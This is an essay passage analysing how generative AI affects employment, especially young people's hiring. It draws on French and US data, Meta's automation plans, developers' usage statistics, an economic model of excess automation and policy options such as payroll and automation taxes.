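In *Generative AI*, published by the French central bank in October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues combined official hiring records with a survey of firms' AI use. They found that total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. But hiring of young people had fallen much more in occupations exposed to AI, such as translation and journalism, than in other occupations.

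The table shows how permanent contracts for people aged 21 to 29 changed between November 2022 and March 2026. The figures come from Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative : 75 000 CDI en moins par an pour les jeunes*.

| Permanent contracts, ages 21–29 | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New hires | −28% | −7.5% |
| Contracts that ended | −23% | −6% |

The fall in the most exposed occupations comes to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year. Fewer young people are also leaving their jobs, so this doesn't mean that 75,000 jobs disappear each year. For example, if an occupation used to hire 100 young people a year while 90 left, the changes in the table would mean that it now hires 72 while about 69 leave. Employment would still grow, by about three people a year instead of ten, but there would be 28 fewer openings for people looking for a first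 job.

The falls in hiring and departures also reinforce each other. In this example, 21 fewer people leave, so employers have 21 fewer posts to refill, which could account for three-quarters of the missing hires. People may also stay in their jobs because they see few openings elsewhere. AI could have started this by making employers reluctant to hire, but so could a weaker economy. November 2022 also came soon after the pandemic, when many people were changing jobs, so some decline was likely anyway.

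In France, as in Denmark, young people's prospects have worsened in exposed occupations, but total employment looks normal at the firms that use AI most. As in the US payroll data, the total can look normal even when there are fewer openings for beginners.

### What firms expect next

Banque de France's *L’IA s’installe dans les entreprises françaises* reports that by early 2026 more than two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI, but most relied on general-purpose tools, for instance in administration and sales. Over the next three years, firms expect larger productivity gains and a moderately negative effect on employment. They don't expect to cut their prices significantly.

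The firms' forecasts may be wrong, but the one about prices weakens Zuckerberg's argument, because the extra demand that could protect jobs depends largely on lower prices. Competition may eventually force prices down, whatever the firms now plan.

Official bodies differ in how firmly they blame AI for young people's difficulties finding work. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French finance ministry, says that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on jobs and that companies sometimes blame AI for redundancies that have other causes, but it reports signs of a slowdown in youth employment. The International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work, said in August that AI makes it harder for young people to land a first job, according to Swissinfo's *AI inhibits job prospects of young people, says Geneva-based ILO* (2026). The evidence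 from firms supports this claim about the present best for junior programmers in the US. The claim is plausible but unproven for young people in general.

### Employment rules and the stage of adoption

Employment law doesn't yet seem to be the main influence on whether firms respond to AI by hiring less. French law makes permanent employees costly to dismiss, which could explain why employers there stop recruiting instead of cutting staff. But US employers, who can dismiss people cheaply, have also responded mainly by hiring less. Denmark has low hiring and firing costs too, as Humlum and Vestergaard point out, and its adopters haven't visibly changed their hiring at all.

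One likely reason is that AI has so far reduced most firms' need for staff only slightly, if at all. If 10% of a firm's employees leave each year, it can shrink by 10% a year without dismissing anyone, so dismissal rules make little difference. They will matter more if AI agents take over work faster than people leave. If AI suddenly did 30% of the work at a firm of 100 people and demand stayed the same, the firm would need only 70. In the US it could dismiss the other 30 within weeks, but a firm that couldn't dismiss anyone would have to stop hiring for more than three years to shrink that much if 10% of its staff left each year.

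Earlier waves of automation affected different workers in different countries. Raymond and Dillon cite research showing that industrial automation pushed existing workers out of their jobs in the Netherlands, whereas in Germany robots mostly hurt young people just starting out. Seniority rules could expose beginners to both problems. Swedish law generally makes employers who cut staff dismiss the most recent recruits first, so a young bookkeeper there might struggle to get hired and then be the first to lose their job.

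Nearly all the evidence on adoption dates from before firms could buy current AI agents. Claude Code and its competitor Cursor launched their versions for large companies in August and October 2025, after Raymond and Dillon's data end. When Anthropic's engineers switched to agents, their work and the company's junior hiring changed within months. If other firms follow, countries with weak job protection will probably see the effects first in layoffs. Countries with strong protection may have several years with almost no layoffs but very few jobs for school-leavers.

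## Whether it matters which developers lead

Employers decide what to use AI for, but Zuckerberg thinks the companies that build it have a large say too. In Meta's essay he expects a much harder transition if developers focused on automating knowledge work lead, and a better one if everyone has personal superintelligence. For this to be right:

- developers must differ in what they build AI for;
- a developer's aims must shape how people use its AI;
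- the leading developer's aims must tilt the whole economy, including the part that uses other developers' AI.

The evidence gets weaker down the list.

Meta would gain if people accepted this argument. It also supports what Zuckerberg asks of the US government in the same essay, including no delays to model releases, fewer restrictions on training data, and freedom to train models on other models' outputs. PPC Land, a marketing news site, points out that the essay never mentions advertising, which brought Meta $59.36 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and pays for its AI. Meta's commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a good reason to compare the argument with what Meta does.

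### What developers say and what they sell

OpenAI's stated goal fits Zuckerberg's description of his rivals. The company defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) note in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*. *Enterprise signals*, OpenAI's report on its business customers, describes the leading firms as moving "from assistance to delegation". But OpenAI also has a huge consumer business, where about 70% of ChatGPT use is unrelated to work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*.

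Anthropic is similar. Amodei has called AI a "general labor substitute for humans", and many companies build Claude into their own software. Yet Anthropic (2026) reports that 42% of conversations in Claude's chat product were personal in February 2026, up from 35% three months earlier. Google offers its Gemini models to consumers in an app and to companies through its cloud business.

Meta puts more emphasis on consumers, but it sells to businesses too. In July 2026 it opened Muse Spark 1.1, a model for agentic tasks, to outside developers. Its biggest AI business is in advertising. Meta's Advantage+ system chooses who sees an advert, where it appears and how to spend the budget. Media buyers used to do this work, according to PPC Land. By the second quarter of 2026, Advantage+ was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $75 billion a year.

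With Meta's advertising tools, a shop owner who could never afford a media buyer can now run a decent campaign. The same tools automate much of the media buyer's job. Developers differ in emphasis, but it is hard to sort them into those that automate and those that empower people, because a product that gives one person a new ability often does work that used to be another person's job.

### Meta's plan for its own staff

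In January 2026, six months after Zuckerberg contrasted Meta with companies that wanted to automate "all valuable work", he and his senior executives planned to automate much of the work at Meta. Reuters uncovered the plan, called Project OT ("Organization Transformation"), through internal documents and interviews with more than 20 people. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (2026) and Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI* summarise the Reuters investigation.

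Under Meta's plan, AI agents would take over daily work from thousands of employees, and smaller groups of staff would supervise them. Executives explored cutting some teams by up to 60%, with layoffs in May and November. The night before the May layoffs, Mark Zuckerberg called off planning for the second round. Meta went ahead with the first, laying off a tenth of its staff, and moved another 7,000 people into AI roles. In June, Zuckerberg admitted that the company had "made mistakes" in an overhaul affecting about 20% of its workforce (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg admits Meta has 'made mistakes'*).

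Meta confirmed the plan but said that the 60% figure covered scenarios for certain teams, that it had always considered moving people to other work instead of laying them off, and that it never meant to cut 60% of the whole company. Reuters couldn't establish why Zuckerberg changed his mind. In July, he told staff that agents hadn't improved as quickly as he had expected, but that he still expected benefits within three to six months. Code changes to Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure had risen by 220% in a year, but changes that reached users as new or improved features had risen by only 36%. Major technical and security incidents had risen by 40%.

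So automation probably contributed more to the May layoffs than one would infer from Meta's spending on data centres alone. The plan is also some evidence that Meta's philosophy would not protect jobs, since the company seems to have held back at least partly because the agents weren't good enough.

Project OT also shows how individual capability can grow while the number of jobs falls. Meta started replacing teams of 10 to 20 specialists with "pods" of three to five people. Engineers, designers and product managers in these pods are all called "builders", which suggests that each person covers a wider range of work, much as Zuckerberg hopes. But if a pod of four replaces a team of 15, Meta needs nearly four times as many pods as it had teams to keep everyone employed.

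A company's treatment of its own staff is a poor guide to how its products affect workers elsewhere. Anthropic, which fits Zuckerberg's description of a business-focused developer better than Meta does, tripled in size within a year.

### One model, several products

Consumers and businesses use AI differently. Businesses often reach Claude through an application programming interface (API), which connects their own software to the model. In September 2025, Anthropic classed 77% of this use as automation, compared with about half of chat conversations. Anthropic also reported that office and administrative work, such as processing documents and managing email, had grown to 13% of API use by November.

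The API's automation share then fell sharply by February 2026, though Anthropic found that businesses were still far more likely to hand over a task with little back-and-forth. Part of the fall may be because Claude Code, which splits one coding job into many small requests, had become a large share of the API sample.

OpenAI's customers differ in a similar way. The table uses figures from *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Vaughan, 2026) to show how much they used Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other long tasks, in June 2026. The last column gives Codex's share of the text that Codex and ChatGPT produced for each group.

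| Users | Share who used Codex | Codex's share of output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individuals | under 1% in 28 days | 16.5% |
| Organisations' staff | 17.3% in 28 days | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | nearly all, every week | 99.8% |

The last column overstates how many people delegate, because an agent produces far more text than a chatbot. Fewer than 1% of individuals account for the whole 16.5%. Organisations still clearly delegate more than individuals do.

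This supports Zuckerberg's view that it matters whom AI serves. It doesn't support his view that it matters who builds it, because each comparison is between customers of a single developer. OpenAI's aims are the same whether the customer is a bank or a student, so they can't explain why the bank delegates more.

Developers can influence how people use AI through the design of their products. Even when Anthropic compared only sessions that ran on Sonnet models, Claude had 0.26 points more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, on a scale from 1 to 5. The company concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. It also suggests that new chat features, such as memory and file creation, may have encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively in late 2025. But people who want to delegate a task will tend to choose a product built for delegation, so some of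 the difference in autonomy between products comes from the users.

Delegating work to AI isn't necessarily bad for the person who delegates. In Anthropic's survey of Claude users, those who used it in the most automated way were the most optimistic about AI's effect on their pay and job security. Only 10% of respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but more than a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60%. These are regular users' guesses, and the most enthusiastic users may also delegate the most. Still, the answers are consistent with AI benefiting the people who direct it and harming those whose work it takes over.

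### What business owners would do with it

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, made a similar point when Meta published its note on personal superintelligence in July 2025. In posts that Futurism quotes, he argued that it doesn't matter whether Meta itself directs AI towards automation. If everyone gets personal superintelligence, he reasoned, business owners will too, and "they will personally choose to automate others' work, if they can".

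Adler compared Meta's position to OpenAI's earlier claim that it was building AI only to complement people. To keep a promise like that, a developer would have to severely restrict how customers use its AI, and it would then lose customers to developers that didn't.

Meta isn't planning rules of that kind. Zuckerberg defines alignment, the effort to make AI do what people want, as "helping each person achieve their goals, not ours". If the building supplier wants to stop paying his bookkeeper, an agent that shares his goals will help him do so. The bookkeeper's agent can't make him keep her, though it may help her find new clients.

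The owner may also have a better agent than she does. Austin (2026), Meta's vice president of civil rights until March 2025, points out in *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* that 22% of Americans have no broadband at home and a third of the world's people have no internet access. Agents also cost money to run. Meta promises free versions, but people who want more compute will have to pay for it.

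Adler's objection seems right, because a developer's hopes for a general-purpose tool don't determine how buyers use it. But it doesn't follow that most owners will choose layoffs. An owner with plenty of unmet demand may use AI to do more with the same staff, as Anthropic did with its engineers. The businesses that buy AI, and the markets they sell in, have more influence over the outcome than Zuckerberg's argument implies.

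### The layoff trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes how competition could push companies to automate even if they would all be better off holding back. A company that replaces a worker saves the wages, but the worker then has less to spend, which hurts every company that sells to workers. The company that made the cut keeps the whole saving and bears only a small part of the lost sales.

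To illustrate their model, suppose seven identical companies pay $100 a day for each job, and AI can do the same work for $30. Displaced workers get back 30% of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half of their income on what these companies sell. Each displaced worker therefore costs the companies $35 a day in sales, or $5 per company.

Introducing AI also gets harder as a company automates more. Suppose the cost of introducing it into one more job starts at zero and rises by $1 a day for each percentage point of work the company has automated. A company acting alone saves $70 a day per job and loses $5 in sales, so it keeps automating until the cost reaches $65, at 65% of its work. If all seven companies decided together, they would count the $35 in sales they lose between them and stop at 35%.

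| | No automation | Companies decide together | Companies decide separately |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of work automated | 0% | 35% | 65% |
| Workers' daily income per original job | $100 | $75.50 | $54.50 |
| Change in daily profit per original job | $0 | +$6.13 | +$1.63 |

When companies decide on layoffs separately, both workers and owners end up worse off than if the companies decided together. The companies can foresee this but can't avoid it on their own. A company that kept its workers would still lose sales because of its competitors' layoffs, and would save nothing on wages.

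In general, if each displaced worker costs the companies ℓ in sales, there are N companies, and k measures how quickly AI gets harder to introduce, they automate too much by

ℓ × (1 − 1/N) / k

of their work, which is 30 percentage points here. A single company with no competitors would have no such problem. The more companies there are, the less of the damage each one bears. Zuckerberg expects AI to produce many more, smaller companies, and in this model that makes the excess larger. Who built the AI makes no difference.

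But the model leaves out much of what Zuckerberg hopes for, because companies in it can only replace workers or keep them as they are, so nobody becomes more capable. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, their spending would rise and companies would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge this, but point out that displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting losses.

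The size of the effect is also very uncertain, though the model gives a good reason to expect some excess automation under competition. Workers rarely spend half their income on their own industry's products, so the example makes more sense for a whole economy than for a single industry such as accounting. The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits on what the companies sell, and relaxing this assumption makes the effect smaller. In a real economy, a central bank could also cut interest rates if spending fell.

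### How long a lead lasts

The leader's aims can tilt the whole economy only if its lead lasts long enough. Yet Zuckerberg argues elsewhere in the essay that AI may be the most competitive industry in history, and that innovations are "quickly copied and absorbed within months". He also calls even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable". Both claims can be true if a short lead wins a developer many customers, but two months seems too short to decide what happens to jobs.

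Employers can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, instead of the leading developer's products. In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg calls these models open source and expects them to make up a large share of AI use worldwide.

Suppose Meta took the lead and made its AI useless for replacing staff. An employer who wanted to automate invoicing could use a competitor's model, or wait for an open model to catch up. If reorganising the accounts department takes two years, waiting a few months hardly matters. Meta also plans to release more open models, and once a company has downloaded one, Meta has little control over what the company does with it.

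The short lead is also a reason to worry less about the wrong developer winning. If a developer focused on automation got ahead, others could soon offer personal agents of similar quality. Zuckerberg's warning about who leads is therefore weakest in an industry with short leads, which is the kind he describes.

However, developers' leads might not stay short. If AI speeds up AI research, the developer with the best AI could pull further ahead. Zuckerberg worries that a self-improving system could have more effective computing power than everyone else combined. A leader with an advantage of several years could decide which abilities to sell, to whom and at what price, so its aims would matter a great deal. Today's leads may also last longer than Zuckerberg suggests, because a reliable product takes longer to copy than a single innovation. A company with billions of users can also shape their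 habits even if its model isn't the best.

Zuckerberg's argument about scarce computing power is also in tension with the claim that it matters which developers lead, since high prices would steer compute towards invention whoever leads. He could reply that developers also decide how much compute to reserve for individuals, but then scarcity alone wouldn't protect jobs, which would depend on those decisions.

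### Steering AI on purpose

Zuckerberg's broader idea, that people can influence whether technology replaces workers or helps them, has serious support in economics. Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002) explains how inventors respond to profit. Inventions that save on an expensive input earn more, so high wages encourage labour-saving machines. Tools with many potential users also earn more, so a large skilled workforce encourages tools for skilled workers. Anything that changes these profits, including taxes and government purchases, can change what inventors work on.

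Brynjolfsson applied similar reasoning to AI in *The Turing Trap* (2022). The title refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. Brynjolfsson argues that too much effort goes into imitating people, because a machine that closely imitates a worker is also a good replacement for that worker. Workers then lose the bargaining power they need to demand a share of the gains. The trap is that without this power, they can't easily change the outcome.

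Brynjolfsson asks readers to imagine that an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every task of the time, such as herding sheep and making pottery. People would have had to work much less, but they would still have had no vaccines or aeroplanes. Most of the progress since then has come from doing new things. This is close to Zuckerberg's claim that invention will matter more than automation. But Brynjolfsson blames the incentives of technologists, business leaders and policymakers together, so changing which developer leads would address only part of the problem.

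Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They distinguish five kinds of technological change, and the table gives an invented bookkeeping example of each.

| Kind of change | Example | Likely effect on bookkeepers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labour-augmenting | A bookkeeper finishes the accounts in half the time | Depends on demand |
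| Capital-augmenting | Software that already matches records gets faster | Small or unclear |
| Automating | AI takes over the invoices | Less work for people |
| Expertise-levelling | A school-leaver can do the accounts with AI's help | More openings, but lower pay for the experienced |
| New task-creating | Shops start paying someone to check and explain daily forecasts | More demand for expertise |

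They regard only the creation of new tasks as unambiguously good for workers. Zuckerberg's "individual capability" could also include labour-augmenting and expertise-levelling tools. A developer could sincerely try to make people more capable and still lower the pay of experienced workers.

They also describe three imaginary AI tools for aircraft maintenance, two of which show how much a tool's design matters. One guides each repair so closely that "any kid with a screwdriver" could do it, and its developers ultimately want robots to take over. The other helps trained mechanics diagnose faults, suggests tests, and creates realistic practice cases. Both help an airline keep its planes flying, but only the second makes a mechanic's training more valuable. The same AI model could presumably power either tool, so the choice between them may depend more on software companies and airlines than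 on who built the model.

Acemoglu and colleagues think AI will often work better as a collaborator than as a replacement. A tool that acts alone has to be right almost all the time, whereas a doctor can still benefit from a stethoscope or an imperfect adviser. They expect markets to underinvest in collaborative tools because companies see more profit in automation, past choices influence later ones, and the AI field is committed to building machines that exceed all human abilities. Their argument for collaboration is persuasive while AI is unreliable but will weaken if AI makes fewer mistakes.

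Gans objects that he still doesn't know what "pro-worker AI" is after reading their paper. This is a difficulty for policy because the same tool can help some workers and hurt others. A tool that lets school-leavers prepare accounts is good for them but bad for experienced bookkeepers.

### Taxes, public purchases and rules at work

Governments can influence the direction of AI in ways that don't depend on developers' intentions. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest nine, including tax changes, investment in health care and education, more competition, and a stronger voice for workers.

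The tax system can favour software over people. Suppose a US employer could pay a bookkeeper $50,000 a year or buy software that does the same work for $52,000. The employer also owes 7.65% in payroll taxes on the bookkeeper's salary, which brings her cost to $53,825. The employer saves $1,825 by choosing the software, even though it uses more resources to do the same job. A lower tax on employment would remove this reason to automate, regardless of which developer sold the software.

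Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas go further and propose a tax on automation itself. In the example with seven companies, a tax of $30 a day on each automated job would make every company stop after automating 35% of its jobs. A tax on profits wouldn't change the decision, because the most profitable choice before tax is also the most profitable after tax. A universal basic income would support displaced workers but wouldn't change the incentive to automate. Retraining and giving workers a share of profits would reduce the excess automation but usually wouldn't eliminate it.

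An automation tax would be hard to administer because an inspector would have to separate the work AI replaced from the work it helped someone do. The bookkeeper's AI, for example, automated 20 hours of invoices and matching, and also saved her three hours by helping her with the accounts. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll and purchasing records, but those show that hours fell and that the company bought AI, not which hours the AI replaced. A country that taxed automation heavily might also lose work to countries that didn't. Removing tax advantages for software seems safer to start with, since nobody would have to define automation.

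Governments pay for much of education and health care, so they could also use their purchasing to create a large market for tools that help teachers and nurses do more. A school authority could choose software that helps teachers support struggling pupils over software meant to let fewer teachers run larger classes. Such choices would give developers of every kind a reason to build tools that help workers do more. Officials would need to know enough about AI to tell the two types of software apart, and Acemoglu and colleagues list AI expertise in government as a separate goal.

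Workplace rules could give employees more say over how companies use AI and employees' knowledge. Meta installed software on US employees' devices to record keystrokes and mouse clicks, so that AI agents could learn to use computers as people do. Many employees feared they were training their replacements. Legal protection for workers' expertise, another of the nine proposals, might let employees refuse such recording or demand payment for it.

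Meta paused the programme in June after widespread complaints. Favourable responses in its staff survey fell from 74% to 55% in the same period, according to The Next Web. Employees' anger may also have contributed to Meta's decision to cancel the November layoffs. But at about the same time, some investors were questioning Meta's AI spending and executives were disappointed with the agents, so it is hard to tell how much influence the staff had.

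Developers can also try to influence these policies. Austin says Meta is spending tens of millions of dollars to oppose political candidates who support AI regulation. Leading developers have more money for such campaigns than most of their opponents. Their aims could therefore affect jobs through the laws they help to pass or block, even if competitors copy their products within months.
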